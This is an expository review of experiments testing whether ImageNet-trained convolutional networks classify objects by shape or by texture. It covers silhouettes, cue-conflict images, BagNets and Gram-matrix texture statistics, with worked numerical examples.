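# Shape and texture in ImageNet-trained convolutional networks: what they encode and what they use

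## Shape, texture and the belief that networks recognise objects by shape

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes images using layers that apply the same small filters at every position. CNNs became the standard tool for naming the object in a photograph after one won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a large margin. ImageNet is a dataset of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and the networks discussed here were all trained on it.

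A CNN learns the rule for telling a cat from an elephant during training, so it takes experiments to find out what the rule is. A photographed cat differs from a photographed elephant in its outline, the arrangement of its ears, legs and tail, its fur, its colour and usually its background. Researchers call such properties cues, and a network could use any of them to classify the image. For some years the common assumption was that networks relied mostly on shape, as people do. Experiments from 2018 on tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that the networks usually classified them by texture. Researchers still dispute what that result means.

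### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 positions with red, green and blue values at each. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The results form a grid called a feature map, which records how strongly each place in the image matches the filter's pattern. A filter with negative weights on its left half and positive weights on its right gives large values where dark turns to light across a vertical edge, and zero over a blank wall.

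The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's feature maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner. Each layer also widens the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a unit. With 3-by-3 filters, a first-layer unit depends on 3 by 3 pixels. A second-layer unit depends on nine of those overlapping patches, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels, and a third-layer unit covers 7 by 7.

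Pooling speeds up this growth. A pooling step takes a small block of a feature map, say 2 by 2 values, keeps the largest and discards its position. If one such step separates two 3-by-3 layers, each value in the second layer covers 8 by 8 pixels instead of 5 by 5. Pooling also helps preserve the response when the object shifts slightly, but it loses some information about exactly where things were.

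The last layer has one unit per class. A function called softmax turns the units' raw scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 3 for cat, 1 for fox and 0 for elephant become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training starts from random weights. It repeatedly compares the probabilities with the correct label, calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The label is the only training target, so if a network becomes sensitive to shape, it is because shape helped to predict labels.

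Four networks recur in the experiments:

- AlexNet, the 2012 winner, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from all units of the layer before.
- VGG-16 has sixteen layers of weights and uses only 3-by-3 filters in its convolutional layers.
- GoogLeNet, also known as Inception, has 22 layers and applies filters of several sizes side by side.
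- ResNet-50 has fifty layers, with bypass connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output.

In the upper layers of all four, receptive fields are large enough to take in most or all of the object, so a network like this could relate the position of an ear to the position of a tail. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that training leads it to do so. Convolution operates on the particular values in a neighbourhood, while a square is defined by a relation among its parts that holds whatever they are made of, whether green dots or lines of ink. Baker and colleagues grant that fully connected layers can in theory capture an enormous number of relations between distant locations.

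### What counts as shape and what as texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) use "shape" to mean the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. This includes inner contours, such as the edge of a cat's foreleg where it crosses the chest. A silhouette includes only the outer boundary, and experimenters usually show it filled in black. Shape can also be local or global. Local shape means the contours and parts visible within a small region, such as an ear or a wheel rim. Global shape is the overall form, including how the parts are arranged. If a picture of a cat is cut up and reassembled with the ears below the paws, it keeps most of its local shape but loses its global shape.

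Following earlier work, Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. For example, two patches from a photograph of fur contain different hairs, but they match in contrast, in the spacing between hairs and in how often a light streak lies next to a dark one.

CNNs themselves offer a way to measure this. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in their 2015 work on synthesising textures, summarised an image by the Gram matrix of a layer's feature maps. For two filters *i* and *j*, with responses F at each position *p*, the entry is

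G(i, j) = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p)

In words, multiply the two responses at each position, then add the products over all positions. Take two filters and an image with only four positions, and then move the contents of the image around:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A, original | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter B, original | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Filter A, rearranged | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
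| Filter B, rearranged | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

For the original, G(A, A) = 4 + 1 = 5, G(B, B) = 1 + 9 = 10 and G(A, B) = 2 + 3 = 5. The rearranged image gives the same three numbers, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The matrix therefore does not record where features were, but it does record which features occur together at the same spot. If only filter B's responses shift one place to the right, G(A, B) falls to zero and the other two entries do not change.

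Discarding position is not quite the same as discarding shape, though. A filter in a deep layer may have a receptive field large enough to hold a whole small object, and if it responds to that object, the Gram matrix will reflect how often the object occurs. Geirhos and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they needed pictures of pure "bottle texture". They used a photograph of many bottles next to each other. Such a photograph has roughly the same statistics everywhere and so meets the definition of a texture, although every element in it is bottle-shaped. If a network classifies the photograph as "bottle", it may be responding to surface statistics or to the local shape of necks and shoulders, and the definition alone cannot separate the two.

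### The shape hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shape hypothesis" for the view that CNNs combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects, until the object can be easily classified. They drew this view from two influential 2015 reviews. One, by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, describes middle layers as responding to parts of familiar objects and later layers as detecting objects as combinations of those parts.

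In the other, written for vision scientists, Kriegeskorte (2015) said that "the network acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Geirhos and colleagues quote this sentence but omit the next, in which Kriegeskorte explains that by shape he means "luminance- and color-defined features of various levels of complexity". A patch of tabby stripes is also a luminance-defined feature, so under this definition the claim is considerably weaker than the hypothesis it came to stand for.

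The most vivid support came from pictures of what units respond to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know why AlexNet worked so well, with an error rate of 16.4 per cent against the runner-up's 26.1. They ran a photograph through a similar eight-layer network, picked one response in one layer, set all the others in that layer to zero, and then ran the network's operations backwards until they reached pixels. Pooling has no exact inverse, so they recorded the position of each maximum during the forward run and put the values back there when running backwards. For each feature map, they displayed the nine strongest responses among the test photographs.

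In layer 2 the pictures showed corners and combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 showed textures, such as mesh patterns, and also text. Layer 4 showed dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The shape hypothesis describes this progression, but there were exceptions. For example, the strongest images for one layer-5 map seemed to have nothing in common, but the map turned out to respond to the grass in the background.

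These pictures are doubtful evidence of what units have learned. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) points out that the recorded pooling positions tie each picture to one particular photograph, so the picture does not directly show what the unit has learned. This matters especially for global shape. If the projection of a dog-face unit has eyes above the nose, that arrangement may have come from the photograph through the recorded positions, and the unit might respond just as well to a scrambled face. Kriegeskorte added that the published units were chosen because they are easy to interpret and "may be the exception rather than the rule". A later survey, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), says a major limitation is that such pictures are interpreted subjectively, usually by the inventors of the method.

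Zeiler and Fergus also tested which parts of a photograph affected the classification by sliding a grey square across it and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and the prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture stayed visible. The face region therefore mattered, but the square hid both its contours and its fur, so the test could not separate shape from texture. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most on the wheel, so the strength of a feature's response was a poor guide to its importance for the classification.

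Their third test examined whether the network matches corresponding parts across images. They masked, for example, the left eye in five frontal photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the activations changed from dog to dog, with lower scores meaning more consistency. In layer 5, scores were between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose, and 0.107 for random places. In layer 7, the last before the classifier, the scores were nearly equal (about 0.069 and 0.073). They suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. The sample was small, and because the test masked single parts, it leaves open whether the network encodes how the parts fit together.

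### Silhouettes, spiky forms and human judgements

*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) tested shape much more directly. It used drawings of 61 everyday objects, in colour, in grey and as black silhouettes, to test three networks: a close relative of AlexNet, a deeper version of VGG-16, and GoogLeNet. The networks named about 80 to 90 per cent of the colour drawings correctly. Removing colour lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and reducing the objects to silhouettes lowered it by about 30 more. Baker and colleagues put the silhouette result at about 40 per cent.

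Guessing among 61 labels would give less than 2 per cent accuracy, so the outlines clearly carried information the networks could use. People also found silhouettes harder than colour drawings, and the networks were still about 20 per cent worse than people. The comparison somewhat favoured the networks, which chose among 61 labels while the human participants chose among 657 names, though a general word such as "bird" for a peacock also counted as correct for people. Kubilius and colleagues inferred from errors such as "grasshopper" for a bee that the networks base their decisions primarily on shape. This inference seems too quick. A silhouette contains only shape, so performance on silhouettes cannot show how much weight the networks give to shape when fur and colour are also present.

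In their other experiments, Kubilius and colleagues compared similarity inside the network with similarity as people judge it. One experiment used nine invented forms that were spiky, smooth or cube-like, each in a tall, a square and a wide version. People group these forms by the first property and largely ignore the proportions. The upper layers of the networks did the same, and simple single-layer models did not. Kubilius and colleagues read this as sensitivity to perceived shape over mere physical overlap. That reading is correct, but a network with local shape alone could produce the same result, because spikes and smooth surfaces are visible in a small region, while tall or wide is a property of the whole. In another experiment, with 22 sets of simple solids, the networks matched people's judgements of which changes were large more often than chance. Their errors tended to involve whether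 the solid's main axis was straight or curved, a difference that people reliably notice.

The match with human judgement has since proved partial. *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* reports that the ShapeComp model predicts people's similarity judgements of novel shapes better than CNNs trained for object recognition do.

### Shape against colour

The belief that people recognise objects by shape comes from a 1988 study by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones. In experiments of this kind, a child or an adult hears a made-up name for an unfamiliar object and then decides which other objects the name fits. People tend to extend the name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size, and the tendency grows with age. Geirhos and colleagues cite the study for the claim that shape is the most important cue in human object recognition.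 But the study measured how people generalise a new word, which is a different task from recognising a familiar animal in a photograph.

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a version of the children's test on an Inception network trained on ImageNet. Each trial had three pictures, for instance a silver tuning fork as the probe, a black tuning fork that matched it in shape, and a silver guitar capo that matched it in colour. They compared the activations that feed the network's final softmax to see which of the two candidates lay closer to the probe. The shape match was closer in 68 per cent of the trials with photographs of psychologists' test objects and in 97 per cent with pictures from the web.

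They then trained fifteen copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were nearly identical in accuracy, but their preference for shape on the psychologists' objects varied, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. This variation had no detectable relation to accuracy.

Ritter and colleagues called their measure "shape bias". In this field the term has since come to mean the share of shape answers when an image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, so figures from the two measures are not comparable. Colour was the only rival to shape in the 2017 test. A black and a silver tuning fork have the same smooth metal surface as well as the same form, so a network that relied heavily on surface could still have chosen the shape match. Geirhos and colleagues note that Hosseini and colleagues found contrary evidence in 2018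 even on colour.

### Encoding, using and preferring

"Do CNNs recognise objects by shape?" combines three questions. A network *encodes* shape if an observer can read the shape from its internal activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations while the network stays frozen. A network *uses* shape if changing or removing the shape changes its answer. It *prefers* texture to shape if it chooses the texture's class when the two indicate different classes.

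For example, suppose a network only has to tell cats from elephants and bases its decision on two internal units. Unit S is +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's. Unit T is +1 for cat fur, −1 for elephant skin and 0 when the surface is blank. The network computes S + 3T and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "elephant" if it is negative.

| Image | S | T | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
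| Photograph of a cat | +1 | +1 | 4 | cat |
| Silhouette of a cat | +1 | 0 | 1 | cat |
| Silhouette of an elephant | −1 | 0 | −1 | elephant |
| Cat's outline filled with elephant skin | +1 | −1 | −2 | elephant |

This network encodes shape perfectly, since S can be read directly. It also uses shape, because swapping one silhouette for the other changes the answer, but it favours texture over shape, as the last row shows. Testing only on photographs would miss most of this, because shape and texture agree there and deleting the cat's outline only lowers the total from 4 to 3. If the weight on S were set to zero, a probe could still decode shape from the activations just as well, but all silhouettes would score zero and the network could not classify them.

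Success with a probe is therefore modest evidence. Kubilius and colleagues note that a classifier can sort their spiky, smooth and cube-like forms using only the output of a simple bank of edge filters, although similarity between forms in that output does not resemble similarity as people judge it. Failure can be more informative. When Baker and colleagues retrained only the final layer of AlexNet to classify whether two outlines had the same shape, it reached 54.4 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50.

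The silhouettes of Kubilius and colleagues belong in the middle rows of the table, where no other cue conflicts with shape. The tuning forks of Ritter and colleagues resemble the last row, except that shape conflicts with colour instead of texture. Up to 2017, the case for the shape hypothesis rested on results like these, none of which came from images where shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

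## Silhouettes, glass figurines and scrambled parts

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They first used images in which shape and texture conflict, made by filling the silhouette of one object with the surface of another. They then used glass figurines, outlines, plain silhouettes, and silhouettes with altered parts or edges.

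Texture may outweigh information about shape that a network does have, which they called the latency problem. To get around it, they followed their tests of shape against texture with images in which texture competed less with shape.

For each image, Baker and colleagues checked whether the network gave the correct class the highest probability of the 1,000 classes (top-1) or one of the five highest (top-5). Random guessing would put the correct class in the top five for one image in 200.

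### Silhouettes filled with the wrong surface

The first test used 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects. For example, a teapot had the surface of a golf ball, a camel that of a zebra and an aeroplane that of an otter. VGG-19's first guess matched the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4 and neither for the other 31. Its top three guesses for the aeroplane were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". People in pilot studies readily named all the shapes.

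For most of the images, the network recognised neither the object nor its covering. When Baker and colleagues compared only the two competing classes, texture had the higher probability 23 times and shape 17 times. These results are too weak to support their 2023 statement that the networks classified such images based on texture.

Splitting the images by type gives a clearer pattern. Shape had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only 3 of the 20 animals. The probability of the shape's class averaged 17.9 per cent for artefacts and 1.75 per cent for animals, while the texture's class averaged between 3 and 4 per cent for both. (By rank, texture did better on animals too: its class came 65th on average, against 250th for artefacts.)

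Baker and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is that artefacts come in many materials. A sofa can have any upholstery, while one leopard's fur looks much like another's, so training may teach the network to give texture less weight for artefacts. The second is that animals bend, so their outlines change from photograph to photograph and are less useful to learn. The third, which they came to favour, is that the network uses only local shape. The claw of a hammer or the long thin tubes of a trombone identify the object almost by themselves. Animals tend to have similar local contours, with exceptions such as a ram's horn, and differ more in proportions, such as neck length relative to the body.

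### Glass figurines and outlines

The next test used photographs of 20 real glass figurines, again half animals and half artefacts. Neither network's first guess was ever correct. VGG-19's top five guesses included the correct class for only two figurines, a grand piano and a great white shark, and AlexNet's did for none. Many of the wrong answers were glass or metal kitchenware. For example, the guesses for a peacock included "water jug". VGG-19 still recognised the piano when Baker and colleagues hid or blurred the keys, so it did not depend on their texture. But it failed on all five other glass pianos they tried.

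Glass figurines replace an animal's usual surface with a misleading one. Outlines avoid this because a thin black line on white leaves the surface blank both inside and outside the object. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 and AlexNet on 40 outlines, and neither network's first guess was right for any of them. VGG-19 had a correct answer among its first five guesses for two outlines, a beer bottle that it labelled "wine bottle" and a coffee mug that it labelled "cup". AlexNet did so for one. VGG-19's first five guesses included "envelope" for 19 of the 40 drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark marks on white. People named the outlines accurately, even when photographs appeared between them.

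Baker and colleagues also looked for weaker traces of shape. For each outline, they compared the probability of the correct class with the average probability of the 19 other animals or artefacts in the set. The correct class had the higher probability for 12 of the 20 animals and 10 of the 20 artefacts, which they treated as chance.

The chance baseline is probably lower than half, though, because a network's probabilities are usually very uneven and most classes fall below the average. Suppose one of 20 classes gets 2 per cent and the others get 0.01 per cent each. A class picked at random then exceeds the average of the rest only one time in 20. So exceeding it in 22 of 40 cases may well indicate some sensitivity to the outlines, although far too little to identify the objects.

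### Black silhouettes and the earlier 40 per cent

Baker and colleagues then went back to the 40 silhouettes from the first test and filled them with plain black. This time VGG-19 had 12 correct first guesses and 20 correct answers among its first five, 13 of them artefacts and 7 animals. AlexNet had 15 among its first five. They also changed the colours and, as a control, reduced the same silhouettes to outlines. Together with the first test, this gives five versions of the same 40 contours:

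| Version of the 40 silhouettes | Correct shape among VGG-19's first five guesses |
|---|---|
| Black on white | 20 |
| Red on white | 9 |
| Filled with another object's texture | 8 |
| White on black | 7 |
| Outline only | 3 |

Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons why the networks recognise black silhouettes best. An object photographed against a bright light looks almost black, so the training photographs may include similar images. Silhouettes also contain no edges except the object's boundary. People separate an object from its background and take the boundary as its shape, but these networks have no obvious mechanism for this and may treat a boundary like any other edge. Colour still mattered. VGG-19 recognised the black cannon, but its guesses for the red one included "fire engine" instead.

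These scores fit well with the roughly 40 per cent that Kubilius and colleagues had found for silhouettes. Choosing among 1,000 classes, VGG-19 was right on its first guess 30 per cent of the time and within five guesses 50 per cent of the time. The networks in the earlier study had one guess among only 61 classes, which is easier. For example, a network that ranks "goose" first and "lion" second for a lion's silhouette would be right if the list included "lion" but not "goose".

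Kubilius and colleagues took the networks' successes as evidence of abstract shape representations. Baker and colleagues disagreed, noting that many errors fit a silhouette's local contours but not its overall shape. People still recognised a bear whose outline had been simplified to mostly straight segments, but VGG-19 gave "black bear" a probability of 0.03 per cent. Its predictions included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but not the overall form of a bear. Silhouettes preserve local contours as well as global shape, so a network could recognise 40 per cent of them without representing how the parts fit together.

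### Scrambled parts and sawtooth edges

To separate global shape from local contour, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes for which VGG-19 had ranked the correct label in its top five: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made two new versions of each. One had its parts rearranged, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contour. The other kept the global shape but had small jagged teeth all along its edge.

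VGG-19 still ranked the correct class in its top five for all but one of the six scrambled objects. The exception was the shirt, for which its answer was "sweatshirt". With the sawtooth edges, it got none of the six right, and the correct class ranked 96th on average. Its guesses often included poodles and other curly-haired dogs.

People showed the opposite pattern. Two groups of ten students wrote down what they saw after one second of viewing. According to the figures for individual objects, they named 92 per cent of the sawtooth objects but only 28 per cent of the scrambled ones (the paper's text gives 23). Unlimited viewing time raised the score for scrambled objects only to 37 per cent.

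From this, Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks have access to local edge relations but "no access to global object shapes". The first claim is well supported, since the networks could hardly have named so many silhouettes without contour information. Six images are too few to establish the second. Baker and colleagues chose silhouettes that VGG-19 already recognised, which favours objects with distinctive parts, and five of the six were artefacts. Scrambling also lowered the probability of the correct class, which was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. Part of that drop may come from contours damaged by the cutting, but the changed arrangement could have contributed too. A network that relied slightly on arrangement could still rank "violin" among its top five classes after scrambling.

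The comparison with humans is also less direct than it looks. One student described the scrambled violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar", and all the students pointed out that the scrambled images did not show real examples of the objects. A person can recognise the parts without calling the result a violin, but VGG-19's output was limited to five guesses from a set of labels that did not include "pieces of a violin".

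### Blind to shape, or unused to the pictures?

Most of these tests use images unlike the photographs the networks learned from, which rarely show glass elephants or thin lines on blank white. A network that fails on such an image may lack information about shape, or it may have the information but be unable to use it in an unfamiliar kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues raised this objection to their own tests with silhouettes and edge drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. They therefore turned to style transfer, which can give one object the texture of another while keeping the image closer to a natural photograph.

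Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, tested how well VGG-16 recognises drawings and how much retraining helps. They used 42 objects, each shown as a cut-out photograph, a careful line drawing and a looser sketch with distorted contours. VGG-16's first guess was right for 79 per cent of the photographs, 14 per cent of the drawings and 2 per cent of the sketches. People scored 97, 96 and 90 per cent. Singer and colleagues then froze the network's first ten layers and retrained the last six on about 51,000 drawings. Accuracy on the line drawings rose to 79 per cent, the same as for photographs before retraining.

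So the early and middle layers, trained only on photographs, already provided enough information to recognise line drawings, and the original failure came mostly from how the later layers used it. This strongly supports the unfamiliarity objection. It doesn't show that the networks use global shape, however, because the drawings kept the objects' contours almost intact, including plenty of local detail, and the six retrained layers could have learned something new. The retrained network reached only 21 per cent on the sketches. Singer and colleagues suggest that the training drawings may have been too detailed to help with sketches, or that sketches require some processing of global shape that these networks lack.

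The objection does the most damage to the 2018 experiments with figurines and outlines, where almost all the evidence is failures. It also weakens the first test, because a network that answers "hatchet" to an aeroplane covered in otter texture may be answering arbitrarily. The table of silhouettes supports the objection too. VGG-19 lost more than half of its correct answers when the silhouettes were changed from black to white or red. The contours stayed the same, so those failures can't show that the network is unable to register them.

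Unfamiliarity doesn't help a network find the right class out of 1,000, so VGG-19's correct answers on black silhouettes are sound evidence that it uses contours. The scrambled objects were also stranger than the originals, yet the network still recognised five of them. This is the best evidence in the study, and it shows that VGG-19 did not need the normal arrangement of parts to recognise those five objects.

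The sawtooth result is weaker evidence, because the network may have failed only because the image was strange. The scrambled images help a little, since they show that a strange image doesn't always cause failure. But scrambling leaves most of the contour intact, while the teeth change all of it and add a cue that resembles curly fur. More generally, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) point out in *Teaching deep networks to see shape* that silhouettes, scrambling and style transfer all change shape and texture together.

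Their solution was to train networks from scratch on very simple artificial images, such as wide and tall rectangles, or two bars forming an L or a T. When the objects were plain grey and only shape separated the classes, small convolutional networks reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy. When colour or stripes also separated the classes, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 learned that cue instead and did no better than chance on grey objects. The small networks' success counts somewhat against Baker and colleagues' suspicion that convolutional networks could not classify by global shape alone even with suitable training. The evidence is limited because a wide rectangle also has more horizontal edge than a tall one, and a network could add up that edge without registering the overall form.

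Newer and much larger tests suggest that training data matter a great deal. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the contours of everyday objects into fragments, which removes continuous local edges but keeps the overall layout. They tested 50 people and 1,038 models, including many non-convolutional ones, on 12 categories. Most models did well on intact contours, so the near-total failure on outlines in 2018 does not hold for contour images in general. On fragments, most models without extra training scored close to chance.

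To allow for the models' unfamiliarity with fragmented images, Lonnqvist and colleagues also fitted a new final classifier for each model, using 120 such images at each level of fragmentation. Accuracy improved, but on average the models still did worse than people, even with the largest number of fragments. Accuracy correlated strongly with the size of the training set (0.81), which mattered more than architecture. Only models trained on around five billion images, several thousand times as many as ImageNet contains, began to approach human performance.

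## Classifiers that see only small patches

VGG-19 still recognised five of the six silhouettes after Baker and colleagues rearranged their parts. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) approached the same question by building networks that cannot detect how parts are arranged and measuring how many ImageNet photographs these networks classify correctly.

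Bag-of-features classifiers, which predate deep learning, count small local patterns in an image and ignore where they lie. They work like the bag-of-words method for sorting documents, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. The best of the older classifiers reached about 75 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge replaced the hand-tuned components with a modified ResNet-50 and called the result a BagNet.

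### How a BagNet reaches an answer

The top units of an ordinary ResNet-50 have a receptive field 483 pixels wide, according to the *receptive field* library of Araujo, Norris and Sim. That is more than twice the width of a 224-by-224-pixel input image. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the network's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine the feature maps at a single position and so do not widen the field. The top units then have receptive fields of 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, depending on how many 3-by-3 filters remain. A 33-pixel square covers about 2 per cent of the image, and a 9-pixel square less than 0.2 per cent.

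The network then classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. It computes 2,048 features for each patch.
2. A linear classifier, with the same weights for every patch, turns those features into one score per class.
3. The network averages each class's scores over all the patches.
4. Softmax turns the averages into probabilities, and the class with the highest one is the answer.

Brendel and Bethge explain in *bag of local features models*, the notes to their code, that the network takes the whole image as input and that its small receptive fields have the same effect as splitting the image into patches.

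Suppose a photograph of a flamingo has only four patches and the network has only two classes:

| Patch | Score for "flamingo" | Score for "stork" |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 5 | 3 |
| Pink feathers | 4 | 0 |
| Leg | 2 | 3 |
| Water | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

Softmax gives "flamingo" a probability of 0.73 and "stork" 0.27. If we shuffle the patches, so that the beak lies where the leg was and the feathers where the water was, each patch keeps its scores, because the weights are the same everywhere and no patch's score depends on its neighbours. The flamingo average becomes (2 + 1 + 5 + 4) / 4, which is still 3, and the stork average is still 2, as they are for all 24 possible orders of the patches.

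The contents of the patches do matter. Replacing the leg with a second beak raises the flamingo average to 3.75, higher than the real bird's average. Similarly, Brendel and Bethge suggest that five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a normal photo of a bicycle.

Shuffling the patch scores leaves their averages exactly the same. Cutting a real photograph into tiles and shuffling those can change the averages a little, because the patches overlap and new ones form along the seams.

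### How much of ImageNet small patches can solve

Geirhos and colleagues report these top-5 accuracies for networks trained and tested on ImageNet:

| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4 |
| ResNet-50 | larger than the image | 92.9 |

Brendel and Bethge's own figures are slightly higher, at 80.5 per cent for 17-pixel patches and 87.6 per cent for 33-pixel patches. The 17-pixel version is about as accurate as AlexNet. berenslab retrained all three patch sizes with *BagNets v2*, a revised version of the code, and got similar results of 70.4, 80.8 and 86.3 per cent.

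The strength of each patch's evidence had little effect on BagNet-33's accuracy. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch score with a one if it exceeded a threshold and a zero otherwise. With a well-chosen threshold, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points.

The BagNets look somewhat closer to ResNet-50 on top-5 accuracy than on top-1. With one guess, berenslab's BagNet-33 scored 65.5 per cent, while the ResNet-50 of Geirhos and colleagues scored 76.1. Even with five guesses, BagNet-33 misses about twice as many photographs as ResNet-50 (13.6 per cent against 7.1). So local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but ResNet-50 classifies more of them correctly. Its advantage could come from global shape, from patches a little larger than 33 pixels, or from a more flexible way of combining local evidence than averaging.

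### What the patches contain

Since the final score is an average over patches, Brendel and Bethge could calculate exactly how much each patch contributed. In ten randomly chosen photographs, most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects, such as a pair of paddles, or on distinctive details like the glowing borders of a carved pumpkin. For animals, eyes and legs were important, and the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing.

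In the validation photographs, the patches with the strongest evidence for a flamingo showed beaks, which also led to confusion with storks. The evidence for a book jacket came from the text on the cover, so lettering on a T-shirt could produce the same answer. For a tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence was often human fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera.

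A 33-pixel patch can hold a whole eye or beak. These are local shapes. A beak is not a texture under the definition that Geirhos and colleagues use, because its statistics vary from one part to another. Some of the evidence in such patches is texture in that sense. For example, both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 misclassified a photograph in which a green blanket's surface resembled guacamole. Brendel and Bethge write of "textures and local image features", and mention a cat's eyes as well as its fur.

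Geirhos and colleagues cite the BagNets as a sign that ImageNet object recognition "could, in principle, be achieved through texture recognition alone", without separating texture from small shapes such as beaks and eyes. BagNet-33 cannot support that claim, because nobody has removed those shapes from its patches. BagNet-9 supports it better, because a 9-pixel square is probably too small for a whole eye in most photographs, though it can still hold a corner or a bit of curved outline. Kriegeskorte, in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, described texture as "shape at a fine scale". On that view, there may be no sharp boundary between shape and texture, and patch size describes what a BagNet uses better than the word "texture" does.

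### Classifying from texture statistics

An earlier result suggested that a classifier can do without the layout of an image. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) computed Gram matrices, which record what features occur together but not where, for all the ImageNet training photographs. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the matrix alone. With matrices from the last pooling layer of VGG-19, the classifier reached 87.7 per cent top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6 per cent for the complete network on the same crops.

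Gatys and colleagues thought this made sense. The task is to identify what is in the picture, not where it is, so a network may well separate the two kinds of information.

This result is weaker evidence for local features than the BagNets are. A BagNet's architecture limits its features to small patches, whereas a Gram matrix can still reflect whole objects if the features behind it are large enough. In VGG-16, the receptive field at the top of the convolutional layers is 212 pixels wide, nearly the width of the image, and VGG-19's is larger because it has three more convolutional layers. The features may be smaller in practice. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect on a unit.

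The Gram matrix can also have more entries than the feature maps it is computed from. The last pooling layer has 512 feature maps with 49 positions each, or 25,088 values, while its Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Calling these entries "texture statistics" is partly a convention. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), which uses the same matrices, says only that they "are thought to" capture what matters for texture perception.

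### Photographs with their layout destroyed

Gatys and colleagues also used Gram matrices to make new images. They recorded a source image's matrices at several layers, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the noise had nearly the same matrices. A photograph of a natural texture produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original, while a photograph of an object produced a "texturised" picture that kept local pieces but not their overall arrangement. Matching more layers preserved larger pieces.

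Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1 per cent on the original photographs to 79.4 per cent on the texturised versions. They say that people find the texturised images far harder, but give no figure for people.

Geirhos and colleagues overstate the findings of this line of work when they say that CNNs classify texturised images "perfectly well" even when the global shape is "completely destroyed". VGG-16's error rate doubled on these images, from 9.9 to 20.6 per cent, and the method does not always remove information about position. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box in the lower left corner of one source image also appeared towards the lower left in the synthesised images. They traced this to feature maps that respond only along the edges of the image, probably because the network pads the border with zeros. A Gram matrix can therefore record that something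 yellow was near an edge.

The test is also partly circular, because the procedure preserves statistics of the features in a VGG network and then tests whether a VGG network still recognises the result. VGG-16 does much better than people on these images partly because of how Brendel and Bethge made them. Still, the fully connected layers of VGG-16 have separate weights for each position, so the network could have depended heavily on layout. If it had, a drop of only 11 points would be hard to explain.

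### From sufficient to used

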